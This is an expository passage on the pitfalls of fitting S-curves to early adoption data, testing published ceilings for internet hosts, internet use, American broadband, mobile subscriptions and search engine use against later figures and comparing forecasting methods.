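In a logistic model with a fixed ceiling, growth slows only because fewer people are left to adopt. A forecaster who fits this model during a recession, after a price rise or in a slow season will therefore treat a temporary slowdown as evidence that the market is filling up.

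Suppose a service has 10 million users and is growing at 60 percent a year. A year later it has 16 million, but a price rise has cut its growth to 30 percent. Growth has fallen by 30 percentage points while the service added 6 million users, so a logistic curve fitted to these figures reaches zero growth after another 6 million, at a ceiling of 22 million.

The service grows 30 percent the next year, to 20.8 million users, which seems to confirm the forecast. Then the company reverses the price rise, growth recovers to 50 percent, and a year later the service has more than 31 million users.

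American telephone adoption stalled for more than a decade and then recovered. The spread of COVID-19 in the United States also slowed and then sped up again, but within months. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, describes the American epidemic from March to July 2020 as two separate steps of logistic growth. A curve fitted at the end of the first step would have shown that the epidemic was nearly over.

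*Forecasting* also warns that, whichever program a forecaster uses, a fitted S-curve will flatten "as early and as low" as the procedure allows. Noisier data make this worse because a wider range of low ceilings will fit them. This tendency may partly explain why forecasters kept predicting an imminent peak in world oil production while production kept rising, a pattern Sandberg and colleagues found in predictions they collected from many sources. Not all of those forecasters had fitted an S-curve directly.

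In Castro and colleagues' epidemic model, a lockdown initially slows the growth in cases whether or not it is strict enough to end the epidemic. If it is too weak, cases then settle into a new, slower exponential growth. The initial slowdown looks similar either way, so it does not prove that growth is coming to an end. Adoption of a technology could slow in the same way when it runs out of early users.

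Monthly data give the forecaster more observations than yearly data, and some studies have found that they improve the estimates, but they also introduce seasonal swings. *Modeling Seasonality in New Product Diffusion* (Peers, Fok and Franses, 2010) studied this problem using simulations and sales of flat-screen televisions, which jumped every December. Ignoring seasonality did no harm when the data covered the whole spread of a product, but it biased both the parameters and the forecast when the data stopped partway. A forecaster can correct for a regular December peak, but recessions and price rises are harder to correct for because they don't happen at regular intervals.

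### Waiting until growth has peaked

The usual reply to these objections is that estimates become more reliable after the inflection point. *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, a study of about 35,000 fits to simulated data, gives a rule of thumb. If the data cover at least half of the S-curve and each observation is accurate to within 10 percent, the error in the ceiling will be below 20 percent, with 90 percent confidence.

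That would be accurate enough for many purposes. If adoption stood at 30 percent of adults and was halfway to its ceiling, the forecaster could put the ceiling between roughly 48 and 72 percent. A government planning public services around the technology would know that many more people were going to use it and that a large minority probably never would.

However, forecasters can't apply the rule without knowing that adoption is halfway to its ceiling, and the ceiling is unknown. Fits made too early are hard to recognize. Sandberg and colleagues found that such fits tend to place the inflection point close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. A fit made at 10 percent of the true ceiling can therefore look like one made at 50 percent.

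The simulated data behind the rule also came from logistic curves, so the rule doesn't cover the risk that real adoption has a different shape. Bemmaor and Lee's results suggest that this risk is considerable. Every fit in the table of their results above included data from after sales had peaked, yet the estimated ceiling still rose by another 39 percent for CT scanners and 21 percent for clothes dryers. The estimate for color television ended only 6 percent higher, but its first fit already included seven years of data from after the peak.

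A late estimate is less useful when a technology spreads quickly. With the average Bass values of p and q, growth peaks after about six years, and two years later adoption has reached 67 percent of its ceiling. The remaining third takes many more years, so a forecast made then can still guide long-term decisions. In the example of the 40 percent product, adoption goes from half of its ceiling to almost four fifths in about 16 months, so a forecaster who waited that long for a reliable estimate would have little left to predict. Similarly, the precise estimate of the ceiling for solar panels in Catalonia came when adoption had only about 15 percent further to rise.

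Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound. This is a sensible default because ill-conditioning on its own tends to make the estimate too low, but an early estimate can also be too high. The estimate for ultrasound started at 100 percent and then fell by a fifth. It is safer to report the whole range of ceilings that fit the data about equally well. For the first four years of the 40 percent product, with surveys that can be off by two points, that range would extend from 40 percent to at least 90 percent of adults.

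## Internet forecasts checked against what happened

For the internet, the range of ceilings that fit the same data was far wider. Samaddar, Nargundkar and Chatterjee (2002), in *E-Market Infrastructure Planning and Internet Growth*, fitted three curves to the number of computers connected to the internet. Two matched the data almost equally well, but one leveled off at 2.6 billion computers and the other at about 100 million, fewer than the internet already had.

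### Three curves for the same host counts

The data were counts of "hosts". Internet Systems Consortium's *About the Internet Domain Survey* defines a host as a domain name with an IP address, the number that identifies a machine on the network. The consortium ran the survey and treated its counts as the internet's minimum size, because it could not know how many machines it had missed. The counts also don't measure the number of users, because many people can share one host.

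Samaddar and colleagues had 78 quarterly figures for the number of internet hosts, from 218 in 1981 to 109.6 million in January 2001. They fitted the curves to the first 70 figures and kept the last eight to test them. Only four of those eight were real counts, because the survey ran twice a year by then. The other four are exact midpoints of the counts on either side.

The table shows how well each curve fitted the data and what its published equation gives for two later dates. R² is the share of the variation in the data that a curve accounts for.

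| Curve | R² | Ceiling | January 2001 | January 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gompertz | 0.9977 | 2.6 billion | 99 million | 314 million |
| Logistic | 0.9981 | 101 million | 76 million | 99 million |
| Exponential | 0.8889 | none | 411 million | 24 billion |
| Actual count | | | 110 million | 318 million |

The logistic curve fit the data best, but its forecast was 30 percent too low within two years, so its close fit did not mean that its ceiling was right. The exponential curve was too high, and its forecast for 2005 was more than five times the 4.3 billion addresses that the internet's numbering system could supply at the time.

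Samaddar and colleagues rejected both of these curves because of the back-test and kept the Gompertz, which was a good decision. InternetNews' *The Ever-Expanding Web* (2005) reports 317.6 million hosts for January 2005, within about 1 percent of the Gompertz figure. The curve was also within about 10 percent in each of the four previous Januaries.

Some of this was luck, because growth was much less smooth than the curve. The count rose by 51 percent between 2000 and 2001 but by only 16.5 percent between 2002 and 2003. It then rose by about 36 percent in each of the next two years. Anyone who fitted a new curve in early 2003 would have had good reason to think the ceiling was close.

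The Gompertz ceiling of 2.6 billion is harder to judge. The curve put the inflection point in early 2012, at about 960 million hosts, and the actual count that year was around 900 million. *Internet Milestones* (Kende and Gorecki, 2014) reported more than 1 billion by June 2014. The count barely moved after that. Statista's *Number of worldwide internet hosts in the domain name system* (2019) gives 1.01 billion for January 2019, while the curve predicted 1.64 billion.

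The number of people online kept rising throughout those years, so the internet had not stopped growing. Internet Systems Consortium's *ISC terminates long-running IPv4 Domain Survey, looks towards IPv6* instead attributes the plateau in host counts to the survey's limited coverage. The survey counted only the older type of address, IPv4. As those addresses ran out, growth moved to a newer type and to private networks, which the survey could not count. The consortium has since ended the survey, so nobody will find out whether its host count would have leveled off at 2.6 billion. A forecaster with only the host counts would have seen a textbook S-curve with a ceiling of about 1 billion.

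### Ceilings from earlier data

Samaddar had already fitted the same three types of curve to less data in a 1998 study with Rai and Ravichandran. It used host counts up to January 1994, when the internet had about 2.2 million hosts. The exponential did best, so they found no ceiling, but they warned that this curve would probably overestimate growth eventually. The later paper confirmed that it had.

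In the same year, another researcher estimated a ceiling that was much too low. Shuster (1998), in *Diffusion of Network Innovation*, fitted a logistic curve to host counts up to early 1998 and chose the ceiling that gave the best statistical fit, 39 million. The latest count was 29.7 million. Shuster presented the result in June 1998, but the count had reached 43.2 million by January 1999 and 56.2 million by July, according to figures Marine (1999) sent to a mailing list in *new host count data*.

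Van den Bulte and Lilien had described this kind of underestimate a year earlier. Shuster correctly noted that a flattening host count would not necessarily mean that the internet had stopped expanding, because more machines might sit inside private networks where the survey could not find them. The count eventually flattened partly for that reason, but at about 26 times his ceiling.

### Declaring the boom over

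Other forecasters used the share of people online, which is closer to what most readers mean by reach. In June 2005, *The end of the internet rush* (Modis, 2005) put that share at 68 percent in the United States, 45 percent in Europe and 8 percent in the rest of the world. Modis treats a technology's spread as natural growth in competition, which follows an S-curve, like a species filling its niche. Growth in the share was slowing in all three regions. Modis concluded that the boom years were over and that significant growth outside the United States and Europe would have to wait "a couple of decades".

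For the United States this was a good forecast. *On the future of the Internet and everything*, a 2014 Asymco post by the technology analyst Horace Dediu, uses figures from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies. They show American internet use rising from 2.2 percent in 1993 to 81 percent in 2012. Given Modis's figure for 2005, use grew by an average of more than five percentage points a year before the forecast and about two points a year after it.

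The forecast was badly wrong for the rest of the world. About 40 percent of people in developing countries were online by the end of 2016, according to Reuters' *Almost half the world will be online by end of 2016* (2016). Modis's figure of 8 percent, from 11 years earlier, had included rich countries such as Japan, so the share in developing countries had grown at least fivefold. ITU's *Measuring digital development* (2025) puts internet use in 2025 at 77 percent in Asia and the Pacific, 70 percent in the Arab states and 36 percent in Africa. In Europe it was at least 88 percent, about twice the level at which Modis had seen growth slowing.

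The percentages in the 2005 forecast imply roughly 1 billion internet users worldwide. In 2025 there were about 6 billion, a net increase of about 5 billion after the predicted end of the boom.

### American broadband in 2005

The Pew Research Center's internet project made a more modest forecast that September. Horrigan (2005), in *Broadband Adoption in the United States*, argued that the spread of high-speed home connections was slowing and would probably slow further. The number of Americans with such a connection had grown from about 5 million in June 2000 to about 66 million, or 33 percent of adults, in May 2005. But between December 2004 and May 2005, the share of home internet users with broadband rose only from 50 to 53 percent, a change within the surveys' margin of error. A year earlier, it had risen from 35 to 42 percent in six months.

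Horrigan asked who was left to adopt broadband rather than fitting a curve, which is a sensible way to get around the weakness of early growth data. In 2002, people who had been online for many years did more on the internet than newcomers, even over dial-up, so they had good reason to want a faster connection. By 2005, a regression showed that years of experience no longer made a significant difference to how much people did online. Horrigan thought this was because the keen users had already switched to broadband. The number of dial-up users with at least six years' experience had fallen from 19 million to 13 million. Dial-up users with less experience were older and poorer than their counterparts in 2002, and had tried fewer things online. About 60 percent of all dial-up users said they didn't want broadband.

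Growth then sped up. In Pew's March 2006 survey, 42 percent of adults had broadband at home, up from 30 percent a year earlier. The slowdown did not come until around 2010, when about two thirds of adults had broadband.

Price probably explains part of the error. Only 6 percent of people who had switched to broadband gave price as a reason, and adoption had risen quickly while the average monthly bill stayed at $38 or $39. Horrigan therefore gave price a secondary role, "at least for early adopters". In the summer of 2005 the telephone companies SBC and Verizon introduced cheaper plans, including one from Verizon at $14.95 a month. Horrigan expected these plans to win over some dial-up users but doubted that many would bother to switch. His qualification about early adopters mattered because surveys of people who had willingly paid $39 could not show how more reluctant customers would respond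 to a price of $15.

His paper also shows that the speed of early adoption can be a poor guide to what follows. Personal computers took four years to reach 10 percent of the American population but 18 years to reach 50 percent. Video recorders took ten years to reach the first 10 percent and then spread quickly.

### When half the world would be online

By 2014, forecasters had a long series of worldwide data on internet use. Dediu divided the share of people online by the share offline. In a logistic model with a ceiling of 100 percent, this ratio grows by the same percentage every year, so its logarithm plotted over time is a straight line. The worldwide figures had followed such a line closely since internet use passed about 9 percent.

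At the end of 2012, 35 percent of people were online, or 0.54 users for every non-user. On Dediu's line, that ratio grew by a little under 20 percent a year and would reach one in 2016, when half the world would be online and growth would be fastest. He expected saturation between 2030 and 2035.

Internet use reached half the world's population about two years later than forecast. ITU estimated that 51.2 percent of people were online at the end of 2018, while extending Dediu's line gives about 60 percent. For 2025, the line gives about 83 percent, compared with ITU's estimate of 74 percent.

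Growth did not peak in 2016 either, since the share online rose by an average of 2.7 points a year from 2012 to 2018 and 3.3 points a year from 2018 to 2025. Growth seems to have been fastest from 2018 to 2020, when ITU's figure rose to about 60 percent. The pandemic is a likely reason, because it moved work and school online. These comparisons are approximate because ITU revises its estimates for past years, so some of the apparent growth between two editions may come from revisions.

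It is too early to judge Dediu's forecast of saturation. ITU (2026) estimates that 76 percent of the world's population, or 6.3 billion people, use the internet. The share is 93 percent in high-income countries and 32 percent in low-income ones, so most of the remaining growth must come from places where access is expensive or unavailable.

Dediu assumed a ceiling of 100 percent rather than estimating it from the data. This made his line too steep after 2016, but it worked better than Shuster's fitted ceiling. The assumption also had support beyond the growth data, since rich countries had shown that most people would use the internet once they could.

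### Following the trend without a ceiling

*Are We Losing Momentum?*, a column in Communications of the ACM, used ITU data up to 2018 to forecast internet use in 2025. It applied exponential smoothing and ARIMA, two standard methods that project a series from its own recent levels and changes and have no built-in ceiling. The column projected that 70 percent of the world and 31 percent of people in the least developed countries would be online that year.

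ITU's estimates for that year are 74 and 34 percent. The worldwide forecast captured 19 of the 23 points of growth over seven years, a good result for a method that did not account for phones, prices or the coming pandemic. The column also correctly predicted that the world would miss two United Nations targets for 2025, 75 percent worldwide and 35 percent in the least developed countries. Internet use fell only a point short of each, but the targets were for broadband use, a stricter test than any use of the internet.

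The column's other warning was less accurate. In high-income countries, the slow final phase of growth had begun when about 65 percent of people were online. The column warned that this phase could begin at 42 percent in middle-income countries and at 13 percent in low-income ones. It presented these figures, which came from the low end of the forecast range, as a risk rather than as its central forecast.

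Internet use in low-income countries has clearly passed 13 percent without levelling off there. ITU put it at 23 percent in its 2025 edition and 32 percent in its 2026 edition. A nine-point rise in one year is too large to be all new users, so much of it probably comes from revised estimates. In the least developed countries, a slightly different group, the number of users was still growing by 7.4 percent a year in 2025.

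The column was also cautious about high-income countries, treating 85 percent as universal access because use there seemed to have leveled off between 80 and 90 percent. ITU now puts those countries at 93 percent, so the apparent ceiling was several points too low, even late in adoption.

### Stage, horizon and new ways to get online

Weiss (2012), in *Forrester Finds Half of World's Population Will Be Online by 2017*, reported that the research firm Forrester expected 3.5 billion people, about 47 percent of the world's population, to be online in 2017. Almost half the world was online by the end of 2016, so this five-year forecast was close but slightly too low.

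The market research firm eMarketer did worse over four years. *100% Internet Penetration*, by a blogger writing as cc (2018), collects two of eMarketer's forecasts for 2020, which are included here with the other worldwide forecasts.

| Forecast | Share online in the latest data | Year forecast | Forecast | ITU estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymco, line continued | 35% (2012) | 2025 | about 83% | 74% |
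| eMarketer, June 2016 | 44% (2015) | 2020 | 54.6% | about 60% |
| eMarketer, April 2017 | 45% (2016) | 2020 | 52.2% | about 60% |
| Communications of the ACM | 51% (2018) | 2025 | 70% | 74% |

eMarketer's second forecast for 2020 was 2.4 points lower than its first, mainly because it had cut its estimate of how many people were already online in 2016 by 2.2 points. In both forecasts, eMarketer assumed that each year would add fewer users than the last, as on the upper half of an S-curve. A stricter definition of a user may explain part of the gap between eMarketer's figures and ITU's, but eMarketer also expected a gain of less than eight points from 2016 to 2020, while ITU's figures rose by more than ten.

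A short horizon therefore helped but did not guarantee accuracy. The Gompertz curve for hosts was almost exactly right after four years and about 60 percent too high after 18, though much of that later gap reflects the survey's loss of coverage. But Pew's forecast was wrong within months. Horrigan and eMarketer both expected growth to slow sooner than it did, and so did Modis outside the United States. Trend methods with no ceiling avoided that mistake, but they would eventually have been wrong too, since their forecasts can exceed 100 percent.

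The stage of growth mattered more, partly because it determined how much further use could rise. When Modis wrote, American internet use could rise by at most 32 more percentage points, so a forecast of slow growth could not be very far off. In the rest of the world, it could rise by 92 points. The American slowdown was also better evidence of a ceiling, because most people there who wanted the internet could already get it. In poorer countries, use was low largely because people had no affordable connection, and no one could tell from the growth figures up to 2005 how many would go online once they had one.

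For most of them, that connection was a mobile phone. In 2025 the world had 99 mobile broadband subscriptions per 100 people and only 20 fixed ones. These figures exaggerate the difference, because households share fixed connections and some people have several mobile subscriptions, but low-income countries had less than one fixed subscription per 100 people. Fixed telephone lines, which carried much of the early internet into homes, peaked in 2006 at 19 per 100 people worldwide. If people had needed one of those lines to get online, Modis might well have been right about the wait.

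Some forecasters recognized that mobile devices could speed up internet growth but could not estimate the effect. *Future Web Growth and its Consequences for Web Search Architectures* (2013) modeled the number of internet users from data that ended when about 26 percent of the world was online. It warned that smartphones could cause a sudden jump in use, and that there was no historical data for modeling one. In 2002, Samaddar and colleagues had already listed cell phones and pocket computers among the things that might push growth above their curve, but they had no figures for them to put into the equations.

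## Mobile phones and search: ceilings that moved and use that deepened

Mobile operators know how many subscriptions they have sold, so forecasters of mobile phone use had firmer data than those who relied on counts of internet hosts. Many of the ceilings they published were still far too low.

### Published ceilings and later figures

In *Has Portugal gone wireless?*, Botelho and Pinto (2000) fitted three curves to quarterly counts of Portuguese mobile subscriptions. The data ran from late 1995 to mid-2000, by which time the country had about 10 million people and 5 million subscriptions. They dropped the exponential curve because it grew by 18 percent every quarter, clearly faster than subscriptions had recently been growing. The Gompertz curve leveled off at 12.5 million subscriptions, which they thought unreasonable for a population of that size. The logistic curve matched the latest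 figures well and put the ceiling at 6.7 million, or 67.4 percent of the population, with a 95 percent interval from 61.4 to 73.4 percent.

The World Bank's *Mobile Cellular Subscriptions in Portugal* lists 77 subscriptions per 100 people in 2001, already above the whole interval. CEIC's *Portugal Number of Subscriber Mobile* lists 12.8 million subscriptions in 2023, within about 2 percent of the Gompertz ceiling that Botelho and Pinto had rejected.

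They had good reasons to reject it, because the Gompertz curve also overestimated growth in the most recent quarters. Barros and Cadima had earlier fitted the same kind of curve to data ending nine months sooner and got ceilings from 13 million to 173 million, a range so wide that the method will sometimes be right by luck. They gave up on fitting and used their judgment to set a ceiling of 70 subscriptions per 100 people.

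The logistic curve fitted well partly because growth had just slowed. Botelho and Pinto dated the inflection point to early 1999 and concluded that mobile phone use had begun to level off. But the slowdown was brief, and over 2000 as a whole, subscriptions rose by 19 per 100 people, compared with 15 in each of the two previous years.

Forecasts for other countries can be checked the same way. *The diffusion of mobile telecommunications services in Korea* (Lee and Cho, 2007) used a logistic model and data from 1984 to 2002. Its ceiling was 71.3 percent of the population, according to *Modeling and Forecasting the Diffusion of Mobile Telephony in Albania and Turkey* (Braimllari and Kraja, 2019), which reviews many such forecasts. *Mobile Communications within the European Union* (Frank, 2003) forecast that Finland would level off at about 92 percent. Braimllari and Kraja give that estimate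 as 91.7 percent, reached in 2009, from data that ended in 1998. For Greece, *Diffusion models of mobile telephony in Greece* (Michalakelis, Varoutas and Sphicopoulos, 2008) fitted eight models, with ceilings from 111 to 126 percent.

The table compares these ceilings with what happened, using the World Bank's matching series for Finland, South Korea and Greece. All levels are subscriptions per 100 people.

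| Country | Last data used | Level then | Estimated ceiling | First year above it | Peak | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 1998 | 55 | 92 | 2004 | 172 (2012) | 127 (2023) |
| Portugal | mid-2000 | about 50 | 67 | 2001 | 133 (2008) | 124 (2024) |
| South Korea | 2002 | 68 | 71 | 2004 | 173 (2024) | 173 (2024) |
| Greece | September 2005 | 109 | 111–126 | never above 126 | 125 (2008) | 114 (2024) |

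The estimated ceiling for South Korea was only three points above the last observation, similar to the underestimates Van den Bulte and Lilien had found for other products. South Korea passed that ceiling in 2004, three years before the article appeared, and had 92 subscriptions per 100 people by 2007.

Only the Greek forecast held up. Since 2007, the World Bank's figure for Greece has mostly stayed within the forecast range and has never been more than about four points below it. But the forecast came very late, when Michalakelis and colleagues already counted 109 subscriptions per 100 people. Their lowest ceiling implied 2 more points of growth, and their highest implied 17.

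Even the starting point was uncertain. The World Bank puts Greece at 93 subscriptions per 100 people in 2005, about 16 points below the operators' reports, which included some inactive accounts. That gap is as wide as the whole range of forecast ceilings. But for Finland, the figures in Statistics Finland's *Telecommunications 2008* (2009) are within about two points of the World Bank's for every year from 2002 to 2008.

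Sources differ on what the Portuguese forecast was. Braimllari and Kraja give it as 95 percent, citing *The diffusion of cellular phones in Portugal* (2004), the journal version of Botelho and Pinto's paper. They probably confused the forecast with the 95 percent confidence level. Carvalho (2006), in *Diffusion of mobile phones in Portugal*, cites the same article for a ceiling of 67.4 percent and lists that forecast among several predictions that "proved to be far from the truth".

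### Subscriptions and people

Mobile subscriptions can exceed 100 per 100 people because the World Bank counts every prepaid and contract subscription. Someone with a work phone and a personal phone counts twice, as does someone with a prepaid card and a contract. The maximum number of subscriptions therefore can't be read as the maximum number of users.

Several forecasters had data on subscriptions but judged their results by limits that apply to numbers of people. In *The Diffusion Process of Mobile Telephony in Europe* (2003), Dones Tacero and Pérez García used data up to 2000 to estimate ceilings for the 15 countries then in the European Union. Their first method gave 54 percent for France, 227 percent for the United Kingdom and 174 percent for the EU as a whole. It gave no ceiling for Germany or Greece because growth there had not yet started to slow. A Bass model put the EU's ceiling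 at 156 percent.

They rejected ceilings far above 100 percent as unacceptable and switched to a more flexible curve, with a ceiling of 96 percent. The euro area, a slightly different group of countries, had 122.5 subscriptions per 100 people in 2018, according to the World Bank's *Mobile Cellular Subscriptions in the Euro Area*. That figure is between the ceiling they adopted and the ones they rejected.

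Dones Tacero and Pérez García allowed for second phones. If nobody under 14 had a phone, about 82 of every 100 Europeans could have one. For those 82 to hold 96 subscriptions, 14 of them, or about one in six, would need a second. The paper puts this share at 8 percent because its formula counts anyone with two subscriptions as having three. If they had calculated the share correctly, they might have found it easier to imagine a ceiling above 100 percent.

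Some of these ceilings look much better as forecasts of how many people would have a phone. Braimllari and Kraja cite an industry estimate that 85 percent of Europeans subscribed to a mobile service at the end of 2017. Together with the euro area's subscription rate, that implies roughly 1.4 subscriptions per subscriber. Frank had argued that Finland's ceiling of 92 percent should apply to the whole EU, which was about 7 points above the estimated share of people who subscribed and about 30 points below the number of subscriptions per 100 people.

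The two measures can even move in opposite directions. In Albania, the number of subscriptions rose by 7.6 percent in 2017, to 3.6 million, while the number used in the last three months of the year fell by 5.9 percent, to about 3.2 million.

The world had 8.9 billion mobile subscriptions in 2023, or 111 per 100 people, according to ITU's *Broadband subscriptions continue to grow strongly* (2023). That doesn't mean everyone had a phone. As recently as 2017, about a third of the world's people had no subscription.

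Some of the swings in the table also look like changes in counting. Finland's rate fell from 172 to 136 between 2012 and 2013. Finns are unlikely to have given up a fifth of their subscriptions in a year, so operators or statisticians probably changed what they counted. A forecaster who had predicted Finland's rate perfectly up to 2012 would have been wrong by 36 points a year later, with little change in how many Finns used phones.

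### Prepaid cards, prices and new networks

Second subscriptions explain how the totals passed 100, but mobile phones also reached many people whom early forecasts had left out. Carvalho attributes the takeoff in Portugal mainly to prepaid cards. In September 1995 the operator TMN introduced a prepaid card that customers could recharge at any cash machine. The card let people control their spending and made phones accessible to those on low incomes.

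TMN's subscriber numbers grew by 129 percent in 1997. Prepaid customers made up 63 percent of its base by the end of that year and 85 percent by June 1999. Across all operators, Portugal went from 3 subscriptions per 100 people in 1995 to 46 in 1999.

Portugal was well behind the EU average in mobile phones in 1995 but overtook it within about two years. A forecaster at the time would have had little reason to expect this, because both the early data and the country's record with earlier products suggested slow adoption. Carvalho cites a study of 137 new products in 16 European countries, in which sales took an average of 9.3 years to take off in Portugal, the longest of any country, compared with 3.3 years in Denmark.

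Prepaid cards may not deserve all the credit, because TMN's starter kits also included a subsidized phone and a competitor copied the idea a year later. Nor can the cards fully explain why Botelho and Pinto's ceiling was too low, since most of their data came from after the cards appeared. The main gap in the data by then was how many more subscriptions people would want once nearly everyone they knew had a phone and a spare card cost little to keep.

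The effect of falling prices on adoption is hard to measure. In Greece, prices fell by about 54 percent in three to four years, according to Michalakelis and colleagues. But *Effect of price on the diffusion of cellular subscriptions in Finland* (Karine, Frank and Laine, 2004) found that neither call charges nor phone prices significantly predicted adoption.

Price may still have mattered. Finnish prices had fallen at a fairly constant pace, and Karine and colleagues suggest that the logistic curve may already have captured the effect of that decline. If so, the forecast, like one from the Bass model, depends on prices continuing to fall in the same way. A new pricing plan that suddenly brings in poorer customers would break that assumption.

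New networks changed how many people could have a mobile phone and what they could do with it. The first networks were analog, and the available radio frequencies limited how many customers they could serve. Digital networks, which most EU countries introduced in 1992 or 1993, used the same frequencies much more efficiently. In *The diffusion of mobile telecommunications services in the European Union*, Gruber and Verboven (2001) found that the switch to digital and the extra capacity had a major effect on adoption. A curve fitted to adoption in the analog years would therefore have reflected network capacity as well as demand for phones.

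Gruber and Verboven knew about the switch to digital, and their data, from 1984 to 1997, included several years of digital growth, but they still underestimated the ceiling. They put it at about 60 subscriptions per 100 people for the EU. Finland had passed that level by 1999, and the EU as a whole had reached about 70 by the end of 2000, according to Dones Tacero and Pérez García. In many countries, mobile phones took off only around 1997, just as Gruber and Verboven's data ended.

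The next generations of networks put the internet on the phone. In the five years to 2023, mobile broadband subscriptions grew by 27 percent worldwide, compared with 7 percent for mobile subscriptions overall. Many people who already had a phone were therefore still adopting mobile internet, its main new use.

A product can thus change while people are adopting it. The early data for Portugal come from a time when a mobile phone meant an expensive contract for making calls. By the time most Portuguese had a phone, the service was cheap, prepaid and included text messages, and it later offered internet access. Each version appealed to people who hadn't wanted the one before, or gave existing users a reason to take another subscription.

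Forecasters often anticipated this. Botelho and Pinto warned that a new type of network due in 2002 might speed up growth again, and suggested that future models should allow people to hold more than one subscription. Dones Tacero and Pérez García listed changes in technology, new services and a moving ceiling among the things their basic model left out. Models with a moving ceiling could not have helped until data on the new services were available.

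### Search engines before 2012

Mobile forecasts went wrong mostly by underestimating how far adoption would rise. With search engines, a forecaster could have predicted the share of people who would use them almost perfectly and still missed most of the growth in how much they were used.

For a decade, the Pew Research Center asked American internet users whether they used search engines at all and whether they did so on a typical day. Its *Search Engine Use 2012* (2012) reports that more than eight in ten already used them in 2002. Fallows's *Search Engine Use Study* puts typical-day use at 49 percent in May 2008, up 69 percent since January 2002, which implies a starting level of about 29 percent.

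Pew Research Center's *Big jump in search engine use* reports the typical-day figure from the September 2005 survey, and the legal information company Justia repeats the share who had ever used search. The 2011 figures come from MarketingCharts' *Search, Email Leading Online Activities*.

| Survey | Internet users who used search engines | Who used them on a typical day |
|---|---|---|
| January 2002 | over 80% | about 29% |
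| June 2004 | 84% | 30% |
| September 2005 | 90% | 41% |
| May 2008 | not given | 49% |
| 2011 | 92% | 59% |
| February 2012 | 91% | 59% |

The share who used search at all rose by about ten percentage points in ten years, while the share who searched on a typical day doubled. Search engine users also searched more often. In 2004, 35 percent of them searched at least once a day, according to beSpacific's *Search Engine Use Continues to Remain Strong*, which quotes a Pew memo. In 2012, 54 percent did.

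The contrast also holds among all Americans, including those who weren't online. Pew Research Center found that 52 percent of all Americans used search engines in January 2002 and 73 percent in February 2012. Most of that increase came from more people getting online. Combining these figures with those in the table suggests that the share of Americans who searched on a typical day rose from just under a fifth to nearly half. The share who used search engines at all grew by 40 percent over the decade, while the share who searched on a typical day grew by about 150 percent.

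The number of Americans using search engines on a typical day rose from 38 million to 59 million in the 15 months after mid-2004. A forecaster who fitted an S-curve to the share of internet users who searched could have concluded in mid-2004 that search had nearly finished growing. That share was already 84 percent, so it could rise by at most 16 points, and any sensible estimate of its ceiling would have been close to its 2012 level of 91 percent.

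An S-curve fitted to daily use in June 2004 would have put its ceiling at about 30 percent, because the share had barely moved since January 2002. Two surveys are too few to show that nothing happened in between, and people may have been searching less than usual in June. But a forecaster with only those figures would have had no sign that daily use was about to double.

Daily search was limited partly by how many people went online each day. Pew Research Center's 2004 memo estimated that 107 million Americans, or 84 percent of internet users, had used search engines, which implies about 127 million internet users. Only about 64 million of them were online on a typical day. Even if all 64 million had used a search engine, daily search couldn't have gone much above 50 percent of internet users. It passed that level only after more people had begun to use the internet every day. The spread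 of home broadband in those years probably helped.

More frequent internet use can't account for all of the growth in daily search. Of the 64 million Americans online on a typical day in 2004, 38 million, or 59 percent, used a search engine. By 2012, daily search had reached 59 percent of all internet users, whether or not they were online that day. If the share of people online who searched had stayed the same, every internet user would have had to be online every day. Some surely weren't, so people must also have begun to search on more of the days when they were online.

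Better search engines are one likely reason. In 2012, 52 percent of searchers told Pew that results had become more relevant and useful over time, and only 7 percent said they had become less so. Many people had also changed search engines, with the share of searchers who used Google most rising from 47 percent in 2004 to 83 percent in 2012. Like the mobile phone, search improved after most of its eventual users had already tried it.

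Daily use of search engines was also much less evenly spread than having ever used them. In the 2008 survey, 66 percent of internet users with a college degree searched on a typical day, compared with 32 percent of those who had never gone to college, according to Search Engine Land's *Pew*. Since about nine in ten internet users had used search engines by then, many of the less educated had presumably tried search without making it a habit.

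Daily use of a tool can level off too, years after the share of people who use it at all stops growing. About 60 percent of internet users sent or read email on a typical day in 2008, and 61 percent did in 2011, although more than 90 percent used email at all. In both 2011 and 2012, 59 percent used search daily. The number of searches per person could keep rising even after daily use levels off.

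About half of American adults used chatbots in early 2026. Like the 84 percent for search in 2004, that figure measures how many people use the tool. Forecasting how much people will come to rely on chatbots requires separate data on daily use over time. If chatbots follow the same path as search, daily use may look flat for a few years before most of the growth occurs.

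## Forecast accuracy across many technologies

A forecasting method may have worked for the internet, mobile phones or search by luck. Researchers have to run the same back-test on many technologies to find out which methods forecast well in general.

### Simple and flexible curves

In *Forecasting with growth curves* (1995), Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam fitted 17 growth models to 25 series on telephone use from 15 countries. They used 20 years of data to forecast the next 10 or 11 years. The logistic, the Gompertz and the local logistic (a logistic curve that restarts from the latest observation) significantly outperformed more flexible models such as the extended logistic.

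A flexible curve's extra parameters can fit accidents in the early data that don't recur. Bemmaor and Lee similarly found that a flexible model did better than the Bass model one period ahead but worse three periods ahead. Forecasters rarely have twenty years of data, though, and the ranking might be different for a product with four or five yearly observations.

Meade and Islam (1998), in *Technological forecasting*, sorted 29 models into three classes according to when growth peaks. Using simulated data, they found it easier to identify a suitable class than the best model. The choice of class greatly affects the forecast ceiling. If growth has just peaked at 30 percent of adults, the ceiling is 60 percent with a logistic curve and 82 percent with a Gompertz curve.

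Meade points out in *Applications of Diffusion Models in Telecommunications* that the best-fitting model is not necessarily the best forecaster, and the internet host counts were an example. Meade and Islam therefore also looked at stability, judged by how well a model predicts one step ahead. But in *The use of growth curves in forecasting market development* (1984), Meade had already doubted the value of long-term forecasts from growth curves.

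S-curves don't always beat methods that ignore saturation. In *Beyond S-curves*, Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues (2022) compared them with one such method, ARIMA, in forecasting the number of scientific papers about various technologies. The two usually had similar errors, but for a minority of emerging technologies the S-curve's error was about a hundred times larger. Glavackij and colleagues concluded that ARIMA was the better choice. Their own neural network reduced the average error by a further 13.5 percent.

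Counts of papers are a poor substitute for counts of users because they have no natural limit like 100 percent of adults. Christodoulos, Michalakelis and Varoutas (2010) report in *Forecasting with limited data* that Meade and Islam made a similar objection to an earlier comparison, in which many of the series measured consumption or production. Good comparisons are scarce, and *Telecommunications demand forecasting*, a 2002 review, criticized researchers for proposing new models without thoroughly testing them against alternatives.

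### Solar power

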